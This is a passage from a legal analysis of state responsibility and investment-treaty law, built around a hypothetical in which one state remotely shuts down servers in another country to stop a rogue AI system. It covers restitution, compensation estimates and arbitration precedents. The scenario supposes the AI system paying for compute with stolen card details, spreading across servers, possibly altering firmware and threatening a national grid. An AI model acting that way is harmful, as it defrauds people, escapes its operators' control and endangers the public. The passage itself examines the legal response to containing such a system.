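| Satisfaction | None | An acknowledgement, an expression of regret or an apology, where the other remedies are not enough |
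| Promise not to repeat the act | None | Due if the circumstances require it |

Restitution should cover the servers but not the AI system. Read literally, it would also require switching the system back on, since the system was running before the wrongful act. No sensible court would order that, because the burden would be out of all proportion if the system then caused a nationwide blackout.

Claims for compensation can also cancel out. In the Danube case, the Court found that Hungary owed compensation for abandoning the works and that Slovakia owed it for diverting the river. It suggested that the two states could settle by each giving up its claims. The acting state and the host might do the same if the host had breached a duty by failing to stop the AI system. But the operator and the hospitals would then receive nothing unless their own government paid them.

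### What the shutdown would cost

The prices below are illustrative assumptions. If a server with eight processors rents for $24 an hour, shutting down 400 of them for five days would cause a loss of $1.152 million in rent. Destroying them would cause a loss of $100 million at $250,000 per server.

The operator might recover much less than $1.152 million. If the host's own order would have stopped the servers after 60 hours, the foreign shutdown caused only the first $576,000 of the loss. The operator also saved about $48,000 in electricity over the five days, if each server draws 10 kilowatts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the AI system was paying with stolen card details, the banks might have reversed the payments anyway. The operator could then claim only what an honest customer would have paid for the same machines, and only if it could show that it would have found such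 a customer.

The $100 million figure is also uncertain. If the servers were two years into a five-year working life, they might be worth only $60 million. The operator could add the rent it lost while waiting for replacements, about $41.5 million over 180 days, unless the $60 million was an estimate of future rent. In that case it would recover the same money twice, a risk Oyarzábal warns of in valuing businesses. Destroying the servers would probably count as force in any case, so the acting state would likely owe full reparation.

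Cutting power to the whole site would harm many more people. The next table gives estimates of the further losses from one day without power, again based on assumed figures. The column for a successful plea is based on the assumption that there is a duty to compensate.

| Loss | Assumption | Amount | If the plea succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent on the other 9,600 servers | $2 an hour each | $460,800 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
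| Extra staff at 20 hospitals | $100,000 per hospital | $2 million | Probably recoverable | Recoverable |
| Payment system's fees | 3 million payments of $20, with a 1% fee | $600,000 | Probably recoverable | Recoverable, except for payments that people made later |
| Shops' lost profits | A tenth of those purchases never happen, at a 20% profit | $1.2 million | Doubtful | Only with good proof of cause |
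| Insult to the host's sovereignty | None | No price | Not recoverable | An apology or other satisfaction |

After a failed plea, the main test is whether the link between the act and the loss is "sufficiently direct and certain", as Oyarzábal quotes the Court. The refunds that the operator owes its customers easily meet this test. A shop's lost sales are harder to link to the shutdown, because some customers would have paid in cash or come back the next day. The host could also claim for a patient's death after a failed plea, but "material loss" under Article 27(b) seems narrower and might cover only financial consequences such as the family's lost income.

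Under Article 39, negligence by the injured state, or by anyone for whom it claims, can reduce reparation. An operator that had ignored obvious signs of a stolen account could therefore expect to recover less. The article applies to reparation for wrongful acts, but the acting state would surely raise the same point when negotiating compensation after a successful plea.

Governments would have few judgments to guide them on the amount of compensation. Paparinskis notes that the Court awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in 1949, when it simply found the British figures reasonable, and that it has addressed compensation in three cases since. Shao, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, calls the general rules "strikingly thin and abstract". The two states would do better to agree on a method early, while the operator's records of rents and outages are still complete.

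### Giving the servers back

Article 27(a) contains no instructions for repairing computers. Applied to the example, it supports some of the following steps more clearly than others.

1. *Ending access.* The acting state must close any accounts it created and stop monitoring the servers. This follows directly from the revived duty to respect sovereignty.
2. *Removing its code.* Any program that keeps the servers off or would let the state back in has to go. Under the French view of sovereignty, so does code that does nothing.
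3. *Returning data.* If the state encrypted the disks, it must hand over the key, since the servers would otherwise remain unusable. It should return any files it copied and preserve the originals as evidence.
4. *Disclosing the flaw it used.* Article 27 does not clearly require this, and an intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw for later. But the operator cannot secure its site without knowing how the state got in, and the AI system may have observed the method. After a failed plea, the host could demand disclosure as part of a guarantee against repetition.
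5. *Handing over evidence.* The acting state has to prove its plea, so it has good reason to share its logs and its forecast of the blackout even without a duty to do so.

The disks need care because they may hold a working copy of the AI model. The copy is evidence and a danger, and it may be the developer's property. If the acting state took the copy home, the host state might suspect that it had wanted the model all along. The host state could keep the encrypted disks while an independent body kept the key, so that neither government could run the model alone.

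### If restoring service could restart the AI system

Switching the servers back on could also restart the AI system. However, the acting state's obligation is to the host state and does not require it to restart a system nobody authorised, so it can return the machines without the software.

After a power cut to the whole site, the operator should first disconnect the 400 servers, then restore the hospitals and the payment system in small groups, checking each group for signs that the AI system has spread. The hospitals should not have to wait until the 400 servers are clean. Engineers could replace the disks in those servers, reinstall the software from trusted copies and run the servers without an outside connection before returning them to service. If the AI system has altered the firmware, new disks may not be enough, and the operator might have to replace other parts or whole machines.

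At an assumed $5,000 per server, new disks would cost $2 million, more than the lost rent. The acting state could fairly object that the AI system, not the shutdown, made replacing the disks necessary. It might offer to pay anyway, because an operator short of money could be tempted to reuse the old disks.

The two governments may disagree about when it is safe to restart the servers. Once the host can control them itself, the host decides. The acting state can ask for further tests and offer its engineers, but a fear that the cleaning was incomplete would not justify keeping its access. If the AI system did restart and threaten the grid again, the acting state would have to meet every condition of Article 25 anew. Its plea could fail if it had helped to cause the second emergency, for instance by giving the operator the encryption key without warning what was on the disks.

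## Investment-treaty claims by data-centre owners

Article 27 gives the data centre's operator no claim of its own, but a foreign owner may have one under an investment treaty. Thousands of these treaties exist, mostly between two countries. They let an investor from one country take the other country's government to arbitration over an investment there. The investor does not need its own government's support and usually does not have to go to the local courts first. If it wins, it can pursue the losing state's assets in other countries, as investors in an Indian satellite venture have done, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2024).

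Suppose the data centre belongs to a company from a fourth country, the home state, which has such a treaty with the host state. The ownership can be indirect. Deutsche Telekom invested in the Indian venture through a Singapore subsidiary, which held just under 20% of the local company. IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal* explains that the tribunal accepted Deutsche Telekom's claim because the treaty did not require direct ownership. The tribunal also did not see the local company's lack of a crucial licence as an obstacle, so an unfinished data centre might qualify too.

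The host state's own hospitals would have no treaty claim. A foreign customer that rented a few servers by the hour probably wouldn't have one either, because tribunals usually expect an "investment" to involve a real contribution, some risk and a certain duration.

### Which state the owner could sue

A tribunal would normally lack jurisdiction over the owner's claim against the acting state, which disabled the servers. Most treaties protect only investments in the territory of the state being sued, and the data centre is in the host state. For example, Egypt promised to protect Spanish investments "in its territory", in a treaty quoted in *Unión Fenosa Gas, S.A. v. Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018), a case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration.

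Tribunals have made an exception for territory that a state controls without lawfully owning it. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, several tribunals heard Ukrainian companies' claims against Russia under the Russia-Ukraine investment treaty, because Russia was in fact governing the peninsula. That reasoning might help an owner whose data centre was under military occupation. Remote access to 400 servers is very different, because the host state's police, courts and tax office would still have authority over the site.

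The owner might have a claim if the acting state worked through the company's local office, for instance by ordering staff there to suspend an account. However, the claim would concern harm to that local business, and the treaty would probably not cover the servers abroad.

The home state could also bring a claim against the acting state on the owner's behalf. The United States did this for two American companies against Italy but lost at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The home state would need a court with jurisdiction and an obligation that the acting state owed to it. The duty to respect the host state's sovereignty would not suffice, because it is owed to the host. The claim could also fail if the owner holds the data centre through a company incorporated in the host state, as many foreign owners do. Since the Court's 1970 judgment in the Barcelona Traction case, a government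 generally cannot claim for losses to a foreign company just because its own nationals own the shares.

The host state is the most likely respondent if it ordered the shutdown, helped with it or failed to prevent it. Its consent to another state's action would settle the matter between those two states, but would not waive the rights that the investors and their home state have under the investment treaty. Consent therefore moves much of the legal risk to the host.

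### What the host state might have breached

Global Arbitration Review's *Mobile telecoms arbitrations keeping pace with industry growth* (2019) examined six cases that telecoms investors had won. All six investors had alleged expropriation and a failure to provide "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals found expropriation in four cases and unfair treatment in five. Four investors had also alleged a failure to provide "full protection and security", and none of them won on that ground, though the Deutsche Telekom tribunal did not need to decide the point.

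Expropriation covers taking property and measures that destroy nearly all its value. A short shutdown would rarely qualify, because tribunals usually look for a substantial and lasting loss. An owner would have a better case if the host state destroyed the servers or closed the site for good.

Fair and equitable treatment is a broader standard and probably the main risk for the host. A state can breach it by acting arbitrarily or by defeating expectations that it created. In the Deutsche Telekom case, India annulled a contract for satellite capacity after press reports of corruption. The tribunal found that India had rushed the decision without documentary evidence or sound reasons, and had never given the companies a chance to respond. In the Unión Fenosa case, Egypt's petroleum ministry endorsed a gas contract in writing, and the tribunal held Egypt to the expectations this created. A government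 that attracts data centres by promising uninterrupted power should therefore make an explicit exception for emergencies.

Full protection and security mainly requires a state to make reasonable efforts to protect an investment from others. The ICSID tribunal in *(DS)2, S.A. c. République de Madagascar* (2020) applied it to a foreign-owned clothing factory that rioters looted and burned in January 2009. The police post was eight kilometres away, but the first 15 officers took about an hour and a half to arrive. They fired warning shots and withdrew behind warehouses. Reinforcements joined them there and did nothing for about five hours, while some officers left for dinner. The rest left at about half past midnight, while the looting continued.

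The tribunal found that Madagascar's police could have blocked two gates with vehicles and guarded the factory's entrance, and that neither public order nor necessity justified their failure to do so. It did not require Madagascar to guarantee the factory's safety. The owners claimed €25.2 million and received €6.9 million, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and an attempt to annul the award failed in 2022.

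It is less clear whether this standard covers a cyber intrusion. In 2025 a tribunal hearing a claim against Argentina by AES, an American power company, accepted that the treaty's duty of protection went beyond physical damage. IISD's *Argentina suffers damaging consequences of arbitrary electricity sector reforms* reports that the tribunal also held that the duty did not stop Argentina from changing its regulations. Some treaties might therefore require a host state to protect a data centre from foreign hackers.

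If the acting state gave the host state an hour's warning and the host state did nothing, the data centre's owner could compare it to the police in Madagascar. The host state could answer that it was reasonable to stand aside while the acting state switched off a dangerous AI system. That answer would be weaker if the acting state cut power to the whole site and the host state had not even warned the hospitals.

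### Opposite results from the same crisis

Most rulings on necessity in investment cases concern Argentina's financial collapse of 2001 and 2002. In the 1990s Argentina had tied the peso to the dollar and let privatised gas companies set their charges in dollars. In January 2002 it ended the link and converted those charges into pesos at one to one, just before the peso lost most of its value. American investors sued under the 1991 treaty between Argentina and the United States. Argentina pleaded necessity under Article 25 and also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which permits measures necessary for public order or essential security.

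| Award | Did the defence succeed? | Main reason | Later annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | No. Argentina owed $133.2 million | The crisis fell short of total collapse, Argentina had other options, and it had contributed | In 2007 a committee criticised the reasoning on necessity but left the damages in place |
| LG&E (2006) | Yes, for about 17 months. Argentina owed $57.4 million for the rest | The crisis threatened the state itself, and a general economic package was the only response | None |
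| Enron (2007) | No. Argentina owed $106.2 million | Much the same as in CMS | In 2010 a committee annulled the ruling on necessity and the damages |
| Sempra (2007) | No. Argentina owed $128.3 million | Much the same as in CMS, with Article 25's conditions read into Article XI | In 2010 a committee annulled the whole award |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Yes, for almost everything. Argentina owed $2.8 million | Article XI had its own, easier test | In 2011 a committee rejected both sides' challenges |

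The tribunals disagreed partly about the facts. The CMS tribunal thought the crisis was severe but manageable, whereas the LG&E tribunal thought it threatened the state's survival. They also disagreed about proof. The LG&E tribunal expected the investors to show that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and found that they had not done so.

The choice of arbitrators only partly explains why tribunals disagreed about Argentina's necessity defence. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over CMS, Enron and Sempra, so the three rulings against Argentina are not independent. But Francisco Rezek joined both the CMS award, which rejected the defence, and the LG&E decision, which accepted it.

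The most important disagreement was over whether Argentina had to satisfy the strict conditions of Article 25 before it could rely on Article XI. The CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals in effect required it to. The Continental Casualty tribunal read Article XI by itself and borrowed the World Trade Organization's test of whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, so Argentina did not have to show that its measures were the only ones possible.

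Investment arbitration has no appeal court that could have settled this. ICSID annulment committees can set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as a "manifest excess of powers". IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* explains that the CMS committee agreed that a state need not meet Article 25's conditions to use a defence in the treaty itself. IISD records that the committee found two manifest errors of law on necessity but could not annul the ruling on the basis of those errors. It annulled only a separate finding under the treaty's "umbrella clause", a promise to honour other commitments to investors.

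The Sempra committee went further, treating the tribunal's legal error as an excess of powers. According to ICSID's *Sempra Energy International v. Argentina*, Argentina had argued that the tribunal replaced Article XI with the customary plea. In a passage Mahla quotes, the committee agreed that the tribunal had made "a fundamental error in identifying and applying" the law. The Enron committee objected that the Enron tribunal had relied on an economist's opinion without properly applying the legal tests for "only way" and contribution. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* concludes that serious legal errors may now justify annulment if they amount to a complete failure to apply the right law.

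The committees seem right about Article XI, since two states that write an exception into their treaty presumably mean it to do something that customary law does not. But a host state could not be confident of winning even with good arguments, because CMS kept its damages despite the tribunal's errors, while Sempra lost its award over a similar error.

### Article 25 and a treaty's own security clause

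A security clause limits what the host state promised. If the clause covers a shutdown, the state has not breached the treaty and has nothing to excuse. Article 25 becomes relevant only after a breach, and then all its conditions apply. A state can rely on both, and Sloane worries that this gives it "two bites at the apple".

The two cases over Indian satellite capacity are the closest to digital infrastructure. In 2005 a state-owned company leased radio spectrum on two planned satellites to Devas, an Indian company that wanted to offer broadband and multimedia services. In 2011 India annulled the contract, citing military and other public needs. Investors from Mauritius and Germany sued under separate treaties.

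In the Mauritian case, the tribunal required India to show that annulling the contract concerned "essential" security interests, but not that it was the only option. A majority of the tribunal decided that the armed forces and security agencies could reasonably claim 60% of the spectrum. According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach*, the tribunal treated the other 40% as an unlawful expropriation, for which India owed compensation. One arbitrator dissented because he thought India only wanted to escape the contract as cheaply as possible.

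The Deutsche Telekom tribunal also did not read Article 25's conditions into the security clause, but it rejected India's entire security defence. The government's documents had mixed military needs with train tracking, remote teaching and rural communications, and nothing showed that the government had set the spectrum aside for the armed forces. A host state should therefore record one specific reason for a shutdown and leave out every other benefit it expects.

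Some newer clauses give states more latitude. The trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic allows measures that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. In October 2025 a tribunal applied this clause to Nicaragua's response to the occupation of an American-owned avocado farm during the unrest of 2018. Wolters Kluwer's *Riverside Coffee v. Nicaragua* explains that the tribunal let the government judge what was necessary but reviewed whether it had acted in good faith. Nicaragua had to invoke its security interests in time, and its measures had to be plausibly connected to them.

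The tribunal accepted a statement the president made at the time as adequate notice, although it did not mention the clause. The tribunal rejected the defence for measures taken after July 2018, when the unrest began to subside, but Nicaragua won the rest of the case on other grounds. Wolters Kluwer expects more disputes about digital security, and notes that Huawei has brought a claim against Sweden over its exclusion from a 5G frequency auction.

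### A case about blackouts

Unión Fenosa's claim against Egypt is the closest of these cases to a threatened power cut. The Spanish company bought gas that a plant at Damietta liquefied for export. Egypt cut the supply and argued that it needed the gas to prevent blackouts that would have worsened the violence after the 2011 revolution.

The tribunal required Egypt to prove every part of its plea. The dates counted heavily against Egypt, because disruptions at the plant had begun in 2006, five years before the revolution, and supplies had still not resumed in 2018. The tribunal attributed the disruptions to long-standing policies on subsidies, gas fields and the grid. In 2012–13 Egypt cut gas to industrial users by 12% and to power stations by 14%, while Unión Fenosa lost 96% of its contracted volume. The tribunal reasoned that if cutting off the company had been the only option, Egypt would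 have had to cut other commercial users just as deeply. IISD's *Egypt found liable for the shut-down of an electricity plant* (2018) puts the compensation at more than $2 billion.

The tribunal was less strict about contribution. It said that almost any emergency can be traced to old political mistakes, so the contributing event should be reasonably close in time to the emergency. Diamond later wrote that no tribunal had set such a limit, but this one at least suggested it, in a passage it did not need for its decision.

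The AES tribunal was harsher on Argentina. In May 2025, it rejected the country's plea of necessity because Argentina had contributed to the 2001–02 crisis, and ordered it to pay $715.9 million for electricity measures that had lasted until 2020. Wolters Kluwer's *AES v. Argentina ICSID Award* contrasts this with the Orazul case, in which another tribunal found that similar measures were within Argentina's regulatory discretion.

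### Compensation while the necessity lasts

Tribunals also disagree about whether a state that validly pleads necessity must still pay the investor. The CMS tribunal thought that Article 27 required payment. The annulment committee corrected this reading because the Article leaves the question open. The Enron and Sempra tribunals suggested that arbitrators should decide if the parties could not agree, but identified no rule allowing them to order payment.

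In EDF's case against Argentina, the tribunal took the view that a state could plead necessity only if it restored the earlier position or paid compensation. An annulment committee agreed, reasoning that necessity is temporary, but that explains only why the state's original obligation resumes once the necessity ends.

The LG&E tribunal made the investor bear its losses for the 17 months in which the necessity defence applied. In a later case, Urbaser, Argentina again established necessity and the investors received no damages, but mainly because their project had failed for reasons attributable to them. None of these tribunals examined what states do or believe they must do, so their rulings are weak evidence for or against a customary duty to compensate.

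Investment treaties normally require compensation for expropriation, even when the taking is lawful. In South American Silver's case against Bolivia, the tribunal held that necessity could not excuse a failure to pay for expropriated property. A host state that permanently seized a data centre should therefore expect to pay for it, even if the emergency was real.

### A host state that acts on another state's request

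Suppose the host state finds a faster procedure than its three-day order, and a minister uses emergency powers to switch off the foreign-owned site two hours after the acting state's request.

The host should argue first that it has not breached the treaty. If it switched off only the 400 servers, had legal authority and restored them once they were safe, a tribunal would struggle to call its conduct arbitrary. If its duty of due diligence is binding, the host could add that this duty required it to act. Even without time for a hearing, it could telephone the owner, who also knows best which servers to switch off. The host should have its own engineers examine the evidence, because a file containing only a foreign government's letter would resemble the poorly documented decision over which India lost its case.

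Pleading necessity in the alternative does not harm a state's case. The Unión Fenosa tribunal expressly accepted that a state's alternative defence may contradict its main one.

The treaty's security clause may not help the host state, because many such clauses cover only a state's "own" essential security interests, and the blackout threatens another country. The host state could rely on the clause if the AI system also endangered its own networks, or if it reasonably feared a foreign operation against the whole site. Some clauses also cover a state's obligations to maintain international peace, which might apply if the Security Council had ordered the shutdown, but would hardly apply if a single government had requested it.

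Article 25 fits better in one respect, because the essential interest need not be the host's own. Lahmann objects to necessity pleas by states that face no emergency themselves. That objection is less persuasive here than when an ally breaks into a third country's computers, because the host is acting on its own territory and may be the only government that can act there lawfully. No tribunal has decided the point.

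The host state could probably meet the condition on harm to others. Egypt cited a line of awards under which an investor's interests are not an essential interest of its home state. A single data centre would rarely be essential to its owner's home state.

The "only way" condition is the main obstacle, because tribunals tend to find some alternative to almost any measure, a tendency Paddeu and Waibel criticise. If switching off 400 servers would have been enough, the host state could not defend closing all 10,000. A tribunal that followed the Mauritian satellite case might divide the loss, accepting the shutdown of the 400 servers that ran the AI system and ordering compensation for the rest. The owner might also argue that the host state contributed to the emergency if it had neglected its shutdown procedure and so had only a crude option left.

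The amount at stake depends mostly on how long the site stays closed. At the rents assumed earlier, the site earns about $690,000 a day. An investment arbitration often costs each side several million dollars, so few owners would bring a claim over one lost day. A 90-day closure would cost about $62 million in rent, not counting losses from customers who left for good. By then the host state would also need a new justification, because the emergency would have ended long before.

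These rules give a host state a reason not to switch off the servers itself, because it can then face a treaty claim, while an acting state that breaks in from abroad usually cannot. A cautious host might therefore refuse to help and quietly let the foreign operation happen, although its own engineers could do the job with less damage. The acting state could reduce this problem by promising in its request to cover any compensation the host later has to pay. Governments could also write an exception into new investment treaties for emergency shutdowns at another state's request, with a duty to compensate owners who were not at fault.
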